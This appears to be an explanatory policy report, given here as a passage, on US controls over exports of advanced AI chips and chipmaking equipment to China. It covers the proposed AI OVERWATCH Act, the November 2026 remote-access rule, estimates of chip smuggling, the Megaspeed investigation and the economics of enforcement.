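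Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) describes how the bill borrows from the law on foreign arms sales for chips between the thresholds. The administration would notify Congress before granting a licence, and Congress would have 30 days to block it by joint resolution. MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips* reports that the original bill would also have revoked existing licences and banned such exports until the administration submitted a strategy. It would have exempted trusted US companies that keep control of their chips abroad.

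Mast argues that these chips are military technology and deserve scrutiny similar to that given to weapons. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed the objection that the bill would take away the president's freedom to position the United States against China. The review procedure would constrain the president less than either man implied, and far less than the fixed ban on the best chips would. The president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress has never blocked an arms sale with one. In 2019 it passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them.

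A limit set in statute would have prevented the reversals of 2025 and 2026, but it would be hard to update. The H100 exceeded the 2022 limit more than three times over within months of the rule, and the performance of today's best chips will be ordinary in a few years. Congress could keep the limit current by telling BIS to adjust it on a schedule or by defining it relative to the best chip on sale in the United States.

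The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. In July Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (WBIW, 2026, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*). Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), but Congress still had to agree on a final text.

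A scandal at Nvidia in November increased support for the restrictions. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers then circulated a revised AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The House leaders of both parties backed adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. The Act had not become law by 1 December 2026. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless Congress includes it in the final defence bill or passes it separately.

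### Controls on chipmaking machines

To replace the chips it cannot buy, China needs factories that can make good ones. The October 2022 rule therefore also restricted machines for making advanced processors and memory, and barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make them. American suppliers lost business at once, while ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling equipment the rule did not cover.

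The Japanese and Dutch governments followed in 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet lithography machines in September. The Dutch had kept the company's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. Neither country's new rules name China. The Dutch requirement covers exports to anywhere outside the European Union, and Japan's covers all destinations, with easier terms for 42 of them.

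Export rules for chipmaking machines also need performance limits. One limit is on overlay, the error with which a machine lines up one printed layer on top of another. Factories without extreme ultraviolet machines can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, provided the overlay error is small. The 2023 Dutch rule covered machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less, which left out ASML's NXT:1980Di, at 1.6 nanometres. The United States used its own rules to restrict sales of that machine to advanced Chinese factories until the Dutch government began requiring a licence for it in September 2024.

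Chinese factories used the delays to stock up on chipmaking machines. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to about 36% in 2024. BIS had foreseen this risk when companies asked for more time before the 2022 rule took effect. It replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines, but it could not impose the same timing on US allies.

A ban on chip sales can reduce deliveries within weeks, but controls on chipmaking machines work slowly because the machines already in China keep running. A lithography machine can last 20 years or more, and a new factory takes two or three years to build, so a ban on machines mainly affects how much capacity China can add later. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that the Chinese foundry SMIC had made on older lithography machines.

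The effect may last longer because a replacement machine is so hard to develop. ASML and its partners took about two decades to turn extreme ultraviolet lithography from a research project into a tool for mass production, relying on specialised suppliers in several countries. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a working prototype that had not yet produced chips, and that people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for producing them. China also needs spare parts and maintenance for the foreign machines it already has, so governments can still tighten these controls years after a sale.

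Washington has mostly relied on persuasion with its allies. When BIS expanded its controls on foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own. The MATCH Act, which supporters also want in the defence bill, would instead threaten allied suppliers with wider American controls if their governments did not align their own rules with Washington's.

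In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman warns that chip export controls could backfire. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, and blames earlier chip controls for giving Huawei the opening. The figure does not separate the effect of those controls from that of China's older industrial policy.

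The satellite comparison is more convincing for chipmaking machines than for chips. China already has strong reasons to replace American chips, but Dutch and Japanese companies have little reason to remove American parts from their machines unless Washington uses those parts to control where the machines are sold. Rules that the Dutch and Japanese governments adopt themselves avoid this problem because they apply to a machine regardless of whose parts it contains.

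## Controlling rented computing power and the customer's customer

Limits on chip sales control who may own a chip, but a developer can rent one from a cloud provider instead. The US government first tried to address this with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have rationed chips to most of the world. The rule in force since 19 November 2026 makes chip sellers find out who rents from their customers.

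### How Chinese companies came to rent chips abroad

Since 17 November 2023, companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips to any country "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule did not specify whether a chip in a Malaysian data centre was "for" the Chinese company that rented it. BIS had long advised that its regulations did not cover computing capacity sold as a service, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Cloud companies had built their compliance on this understanding for nearly twenty years, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026).

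Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* recounts a Wall Street Journal investigation of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that reportedly rented access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The deal covered 32 server systems and was worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, reportedly trained their models in rented data centres in Southeast Asia.

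In May 2025, BIS told chip sellers to treat it as a red flag if a cloud provider would use their chips to train models for Chinese companies, because the work might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Under export rules, a seller who sees a red flag must look into it and may go ahead if it finds an innocent explanation. BIS added that it could put a foreign company that trained such models on the Entity List, which names companies that others may not supply without a licence.

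### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had chosen to limit the number of chips in each country, whoever rented them. Its rule divided the world into three tiers:

- Eighteen partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could receive chips without individual licences.
- For countries under an arms embargo and Macau, BIS would presume denial.
- For everyone else, BIS would presume approval until the country had used up its quota, and denial after that. The standard quota was a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

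Small orders were exempt. A customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

Large operators could apply for two kinds of trusted status, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Companies from the United States and certain partner countries could get a universal authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and partner countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. An operator with 100,000 chips could put up to 7,000 in Malaysia. Companies from other countries could get a national authorisation for specified sites, up to a specified size.

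Quotas didn't require anyone to identify the tenant of every server, but they restricted countries and companies that had no Chinese customers. Poland and Portugal were in the middle tier while Germany and France were in the top one, although all four belong to the EU's single market. Chip companies and partner governments protested. In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the quotas were never tested. BIS argued that the rule would have burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

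The Trump administration took 18 months to produce a replacement. Officials were already drafting one in August 2026, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to covered companies. A covered company is one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews applications case by case.

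Suppose a server maker sells 2,000 H100s to an operator in Germany. The operator plans to rent 500 of them to a Chinese games company and 300 to the French subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker. Together these customers would have

800 × 15,832 ≈ 12.7 million TPP,

so the server maker needs a licence, although neither customer would exceed the limit alone. The operator's nationality makes no difference. WilmerHale point out that the rule has no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies.

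BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that are linked, even if only digitally, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips between two buildings that work together. Morrison Foerster describe linked data centres as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

BIS also counts indirect use. If a Singaporean software company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese bank, the rental counts towards the limit because the bank is a covered company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the same applies when the renter supplies the finished model to a Chinese company.

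Sellers must investigate their customers' customers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects a seller to find out how a data centre operator screens its tenants, including whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the operator refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Being aware of a high probability of such use also counts as knowledge, so a seller does not protect itself by not asking.

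An operator can check who owns a customer more easily than whom the customer's model is for, because many countries keep company registers. It can also verify who pays the bill and how many chips an account uses. It usually cannot see whom the model is for, so it has to rely on the customer's word and on contract terms that let it cut off anyone who lied.

The duties continue after the sale. If the German operator has no Chinese customers at first but signs up enough of them a year later, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips and requires a licence for it. This applies to whoever holds the chips by then, even if they had no part in the original purchase. A seller that ships without a licence must tell the buyer about this condition. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers.

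Online retailers and social media companies have an exception. An operator may provide any amount of computing power for a commercial recommender system, which ranks, filters or suggests products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The exception covers only systems that do nothing else, and excludes any system that generates new content. But the same chips can also train a language model, and a report filed in advance will not show whether someone later uses them that way.

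Operators that already served covered companies above the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS accepts comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could change the text before the licence deadline. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), published on 3 December, describes the rule as BIS first issued it. Anyone applying the rule later should check the current version of section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations.

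| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What officials count | Chips sent to each country and customer | Computing power that covered companies can use at a data centre |
| Amount without a licence | 26.9 million TPP per customer per year | 12 million TPP per data centre or linked group |
| Countries with easier terms | 18 partners | None for remote access |
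| Who does most of the checking | BIS, which tracks quotas and approves trusted operators | Chip sellers and data centre operators |

### Licences for six countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. When reviewing an application, it considers how well the country runs its own export controls and how closely the country cooperates with American enforcement, according to National Law Review (2026).

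Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States do not need this licence, as long as the supplier reports each month what it shipped, how much and to whom. Amazon could therefore fill a data centre in Singapore without a destination licence, while a Singaporean competitor would have to apply for one. Amazon would still need the other licence to rent more than 12 million TPP there to Chinese companies.

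Holland & Knight identify a sixth country, the United Arab Emirates, where only transactions between certain preapproved entities are exempt from the requirement. In July 2026 the US government had rewarded the Emirates for military cooperation by improving its export status, as BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). That change removed the country from a group whose members need licences for advanced chips, and the November rule apparently restored the licence requirement only for chips.

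The department can add more countries. If a government tolerates evasion, the department can also respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### What a customer can do below the limit

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

National Law Review (2026) calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s would also exceed the limit, as would five racks of 72 B200s each. If INF Tech's 32 systems were racks of this kind, they would total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit. With their supporting equipment, 760 H100s draw about a megawatt. In May 2025 BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, so the new limit covers much smaller operations.

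At 40% of its rated speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Ninety days have about 7.8 million seconds, so the customer gets

760 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

By a common estimate, training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. At that rate, 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP would train a model of 27 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Such a model would be capable but well short of the frontier. Meta used about 16 times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The customer would need just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and about ten years to reach California's threshold of 10^26.

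DeepSeek's V3 model is a less comforting comparison. The company reported that training it took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. At that rate, 760 chips would complete the training in about five months. A newcomer would take longer, because DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier experiments and failed attempts, which also need chips.

The limit restricts training more than use, because running a finished model takes far less computing power. A server with eight H100s can hold Llama 3.1 405B in memory at one byte per weight, and 94 such servers fit under the limit. A Chinese company could therefore run 94 copies of the model abroad without anyone needing a licence under the new control.

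The limit also doesn't account for how long chips are rented. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s for one day uses 240,000 chip-hours and triggers the rule, but one that rents 750 for a year uses nearly 6.6 million chip-hours without triggering it. A limit on chip-hours per customer would track training compute more closely, but sellers would find it harder to apply because they have to judge a data centre before it opens.

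### Splitting orders and renting in the United States

BIS adds up the rentals of all covered customers at one data centre, but not one customer's rentals at unconnected data centres. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten providers, for a total of 7,000, more than nine times the limit. If it could use them all for one training run, it would pass 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

Two features of the rules make this harder. BIS now interprets its 2023 control as covering any data centre, however small, where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. The company therefore has to find ten providers that each have plenty of other business. Because the rules count all covered customers at a data centre together, a provider that already rents 400 H100s to one Chinese company can offer only about 350 to the next.

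The company would also struggle to combine its chips, since training over ordinary internet connections has so far worked mainly for smaller models. Providers would probably never notice if a customer joined their sites with its own software, and it is unclear whether doing so turns the sites into linked data centres. But a developer can run experiments, generate training data and serve users on separate groups of chips, and this work takes up much of a typical AI company's computing power.

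Providers can't detect such splitting on their own, because they can't see each other's contracts. BIS could, if it required providers to report when they rent smaller amounts of computing power to covered companies, and added up those rentals by parent company. That would create more paperwork for providers and a sensitive database for BIS to protect.

A Chinese company may find it simpler to rent chips in American data centres. National Law Review notes that these chips have never left the country, so nobody has exported them and the rule does not apply. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. The reporting duty rested on the since-revoked executive order of October 2023. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) describes a weaker measure,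 the Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. A provider that reports a customer may lose that customer's business, so the least careful providers would probably report the least.

### Does BIS have the power to regulate rentals?

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle the question by adding remote access to the activities that BIS may regulate, license and punish under the Export Control Reform Act. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and senators from both parties sponsored a companion bill. The Senate had not passed it when BIS issued its rule.

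BIS's earlier support for the bill weakens its claim that it already had the power. The agency's best defence is that the rule regulates chips. The government has long required licences for ordinary goods when the seller knows that the buyer will use them for a forbidden purpose, such as building missiles. Requiring a licence for chips that will serve Chinese tenants follows the same pattern. Existing regulations also treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, which supports the requirement for operators that take on Chinese customers later.

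The 90-day deadline is harder to defend. An operator that has served the same Chinese company since 2024 has not exported, moved or repurposed anything, yet it needs a licence to continue. WilmerHale observe that the rule does not identify which prohibition this licence would lift. Perhaps for that reason, BIS threatens the operator with restrictions on future exports, which BIS clearly has the power to impose. An operator that needs new chips every few years will probably comply, however a court might rule on its existing ones.

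### Were the earlier rentals already unlawful?

BIS wrote in the introduction to the rule that its 2023 control "is not, and has never been limited" to chips sent directly to Chinese companies. On this reading, a chip was also "for" a Chinese company if that company bought it through someone else or was the data centre's main remote user. BIS told companies in violation to submit a voluntary disclosure.

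The words "for an entity" can have that meaning, which fits a case like INF Tech's, where an operator apparently bought the chips with a particular Chinese customer in mind. But BIS's conduct suggests it did not always read them that way. For years it advised that it did not regulate computing services. In May 2025 it described training for Chinese companies as a red flag, which would be a strangely mild warning if such training already required a licence. Morrison Foerster call the agency's claims contestable.

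A company that followed the earlier advice could argue that it had no fair notice of the prohibition. It still has a difficult choice about whether to disclose its past conduct, because disclosure may reduce the penalty but also gives BIS evidence against it. The threat of penalties may achieve more than any prosecution, since operators that fear being penalized for past business have a reason to drop Chinese customers now.

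### Costs for the countries concerned

The first five countries hold about 7 to 9% of the world's operational data centre capacity, according to a DBS estimate in The Business Times' *'Chilling effect': US chip curbs could slow Asean data centre growth*. Malaysia has the most at stake. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and only about 30% of its data centres' contracted power is linked to American companies. Analysts could not say clearly who would use the rest.

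Delays may hurt operators more than refusals. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expected new projects with Chinese links to wait for months. He told CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that lenders hold back when a borrower cannot say when the chips will arrive. He also expected trouble for telecoms companies, research institutes and governments that want to own their chips, while firms that rent from an American cloud provider would be less affected. The rule thus pushes the region towards American providers, even for projects with no connection to China. An analyst at Macquarie Capital predicted a slowdown rather than a halt, and the Singaporean operator Keppel expected no significant effect. All three commented within days of the announcement, before BIS had decided any applications.

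The governments responded cautiously. Malaysia's trade minister told operators to comply. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials with checks, and said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, while only 1% of the chips went into use there. Wong was more concerned about supplies for local companies than about the lost trade. His offer could help BIS a great deal, because it cannot inspect a foreign data centre without the host government's cooperation. If the licences are slow, other governments will have less reason to make similar offers.

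China's foreign ministry accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries and of breaking an understanding between the two governments, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

### The split within the US government

Jeffrey Kessler issued the rule in his own name, even though BIS publicly credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms' remote access to AI chips* reports that Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called BIS's public distancing from the rule unprecedented. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already argued in public over whether to put Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, on the Entity List.

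Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the scandal over which Nvidia's chief executive had just lost his job. The rule was already being drafted in August, before the scandal, though the scandal may well explain why the government acted in November.

The disagreement matters because the rule leaves much to individual licensing decisions. BIS will handle the applications, normally with the State, Defense and Energy departments, while the Treasury has no regular role. Officials who never wanted the rule could weaken it by approving most requests, and nobody outside the government would notice for months.

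Operators also have to guess how long the rule will last. It appeared as President Trump left for China to meet Xi Jinping, and an analyst quoted by CNA thought the US could use it as leverage in negotiations. The US government had already dropped its licence requirement for chip design software in a trade deal with Beijing. An operator that gives up its Chinese customers by February could see its competitors allowed to serve them again a few months later.

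## Finding and prosecuting chip smuggling

American officials may be able to inspect chips that a Chinese company rents abroad, but they usually cannot inspect chips smuggled into China. Smuggling is illegal under US law, so the government has to find the chips and punish the people who moved them.

### The usual route

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) describes an order for about 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips worth $120 million, which the news site The Information had investigated. The buyer, a company in eastern China, hired a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address, and rented space in a local data centre to hold the chips in case Nvidia sent inspectors. The chips left for China some weeks later.

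Other smugglers work in much the same way. They buy through a front company in a third country, often in Southeast Asia, and may pass the goods through several middlemen. Some label the shipments as tea or toys. Setting up a shell company takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, but investigators can take years to expose one.

### How investigators trace the chips

Investigators compare what a company bought with what it can show them. Server makers record serial numbers, so an inspector who reads the labels in a data centre can work out which machines are missing. Investigators can also use a serial number in a Chinese dealer's photograph to trace the first buyer. Smugglers therefore remove labels. In December 2025 US prosecutors alleged that workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company.

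Customs data show who traded with whom. The Straits Times' *Alice Huang's other business* used such records to examine Megaspeed, a Singaporean Nvidia customer that US authorities suspect of diverting chips. The records included 105 entries for sales by a Hong Kong firm that belonged to Megaspeed's former head, 90 of them to Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. Another 13 entries recorded equipment going the other way. One shipment can produce several entries, and the entries don't prove a crime, but they give investigators transactions to ask about.

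Power use gives a rough check on how many chips a site is running. About 760 H100s use a megawatt, so an operator that claims to run 10,000 of them should use about 13 megawatts. If the meter shows three megawatts, most of the chips are idle or somewhere else. Inspectors have to visit the site to find out which, and even then they can confirm only that the chips were there that day.

### How many chips reach China

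Nobody has a count of smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the number from news reports, court papers and dealers' advertisements. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. For each of two smuggling routes, they estimated factors such as the number of dealers and the chips each one sells, then combined the uncertain figures in a probabilistic model.

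Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), from a research institute that tracks AI computing, follows CNAS in assuming 38 to 150 dealers for 2024, and mostly also in assuming that each sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric middle of each range gives

√(38 × 150) × √(204 × 12,000) ≈ 75.5 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000 chips,

which is close to the CNAS median. The low ends multiply to fewer than 8,000 chips and the high ends to 1.8 million. Most of that spread comes from sales per dealer, on which the evidence is thin. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese websites, but some were probably fakes, and the largest deals are unlikely to appear there.

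Epoch AI's own estimate combines a calculation of this kind with a second one. The second starts from the number of chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It reduces that total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scales it up to account for smuggling that nobody noticed.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
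|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 chips | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimate of total smuggling depends most on the adjustment for undetected cases. Suppose 140,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged total really reached China. The true figure would be 175,000 if investigators and journalists discover 80% of all smuggling, and 1.4 million if they discover 10%. Epoch AI's main text uses a range of 10 to 80%, with a median of 25%, although one of its notes puts the upper end at 60%. The median comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured how often chip smugglers are caught.

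The two estimates for 2024 are close, but they are not independent. Both draw on the same news reports, and Epoch AI reused part of the CNAS model.

Neither estimate covers chips that Chinese companies use abroad. On 31 May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had needed licences since 2023. According to *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026), a supply-chain source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through this gap in about a year.

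### Prosecutions in the United States and Singapore

The largest American case concerns Supermicro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors accused several of its employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, or roughly 80,000 chips by Epoch AI's estimate, to a front company. According to the indictment, the front company had no room for so many servers and sent most of them to China through brokers. Prosecutors specified only part of those shipments, $510 million worth in April and May 2025. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the charges became public, so indictments lag well behind what the government knows. As of April 2026, prosecutors had not proved the allegations in court.

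In a smaller case, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling Nvidia chips. The plea agreement indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Its prosecutors instead charge people with fraud for lying to the companies that supplied the servers. They charged three men in February 2025, in a case that Grunewald and Fist value at $390 million. On 13 November 2026 they brought 41 charges over 917 servers against a fifth person, a company director, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). At eight chips per server, that is about 7,300 chips. Prosecutors also charged two more companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fifth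 Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026). This approach works only if someone made a false statement, so a buyer whose supplier never asked where the servers were going may have committed no fraud.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese games company, which sold it in March 2023. By late 2025 it was Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, and it provides computing power to Chinese companies, above all Alibaba, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

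The evidence that Megaspeed may have sent chips to China, rather than only serving Chinese customers remotely, is a gap between its imports and the equipment counted at its sites. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors up to November 2025, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 would be worth about $1.7 billion. Some may have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

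A BIS official visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre in September 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of a New York Times investigation. Officials suspected someone would ship it elsewhere after the inspection, but had no proof. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records. BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in June, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month, as the Department of Justice (2026) confirms.

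Shipments may have continued anyway. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, received large numbers of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia said the Commerce Department had permitted the shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to have a permit to send such chips abroad, and it never gave Speedmatrix one. Malaysian officials are now checking whether any chips left the country, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*.

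The investigation drew wide attention in November 2026, after reports of an affair between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, whom some US officials suspected of spying for China. The Associated Press could not independently confirm the reports, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). The US attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion about the spying allegation, and Beijing denied it. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) also reported Jensen Huang's resignation on 12 November, but he was back in his post by 25 November.

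The Justice Department has confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, but its statement of 17 November announced no charges against the company or Alice Huang, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Singapore found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences there and barred her from returning, according to CNA's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore* (2026). Singapore is still investigating the company.

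On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, and it will probably refuse licences to supply the company (The News International, *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*). This came seventeen months after the inspection. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying despite repeated warnings (MeriTalk, *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*). House Democrats have demanded records that could show whether officials halted the inquiry (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

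### Enforcement staff and budget

BIS spent $55 million on enforcement in 2024, covering every kind of controlled product. Its whole budget was $191 million in mid-2025, when the White House asked Congress for $313 million for the next fiscal year. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. On their median estimate, that is

140,000 ÷ 6 ≈ 23,000 smuggled chips per officer per year,

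or nearly 3,000 servers. The load is uneven, because a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region through which many of the chips pass. These officers also have to watch for other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts and machine tools.

The Department of Justice reports that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. It also claims that fines have increased eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, but that figure covers all export control cases, and a few large settlements could account for much of the increase.

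### Does smuggling pay?

Suppose that a server with eight H100s costs $250,000. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled hardware may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a premium of $125,000 to $250,000. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction, or $500,000 if officials use the purchase price. Ignoring other costs, smuggling pays on average when

premium > chance of punishment × penalty.

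To make smuggling unprofitable, the chance of punishment would have to reach 25% at the lower premium (125,000 ÷ 500,000) and 50% at the higher one.

Epoch AI's median detection rate is also 25%, but it includes cases that journalists uncovered and nobody punished. If one in five detected cases led to the maximum fine, the chance of punishment would be 5% and the expected fine would be $25,000, far below either premium. Deterring smugglers would then require a fine of $2.5 million per server, ten times the server's price.

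The possibility of prison adds to the risk for people within reach of American courts. A Californian recently arrested on suspicion of smuggling more than $300 million worth of chips faces up to 20 years. Regular smugglers also run a greater risk than the formula implies, because evidence from one sale can expose earlier ones. Neither risk does much to deter a broker who stays in China and works through a shell company with no assets.

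American sellers are easier to reach, but the law gives them little reason to investigate their buyers closely. They commit a crime only if they break the rules wilfully, and BIS has reportedly been reluctant to fine companies that did not know of a violation. Grunewald and Fist recommend rewarding whistleblowers, requiring notice to BIS whenever a controlled chip changes owner abroad, and equipping chips with software that can prove the chips are not in China. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certified distributors, approved shipping companies and digital waybills. Requiring notice of resales would probably help most, because much of the smuggling seems to happen after distributors sell the chips.

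### Front companies at the foundry

A front company can also order chips directly from the factory. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found that a Huawei AI processor contained a die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) made by TSMC, although US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. TSMC had apparently made the die for the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei.

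Grunewald and Fist cite estimates that TSMC made 2 to 3 million such dies for Huawei. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor uses two of them, and about 75% survive packaging, so the lower figure yields

2,000,000 ÷ 2 × 0.75 = 750,000 processors,

and the higher one 1.125 million. That is five to eight times the CNAS median for chips smuggled in 2024, though each processor is slower than an H100. A few orders at one foundry may thus have given China more computing power than a year of smuggling.

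In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to treat a count of 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. Customers could easily avoid it by ordering dies just below that number and having a packaging company build them into a more powerful product. BIS (2025) acknowledged that contracts could also prevent a foundry from examining a customer's design files.

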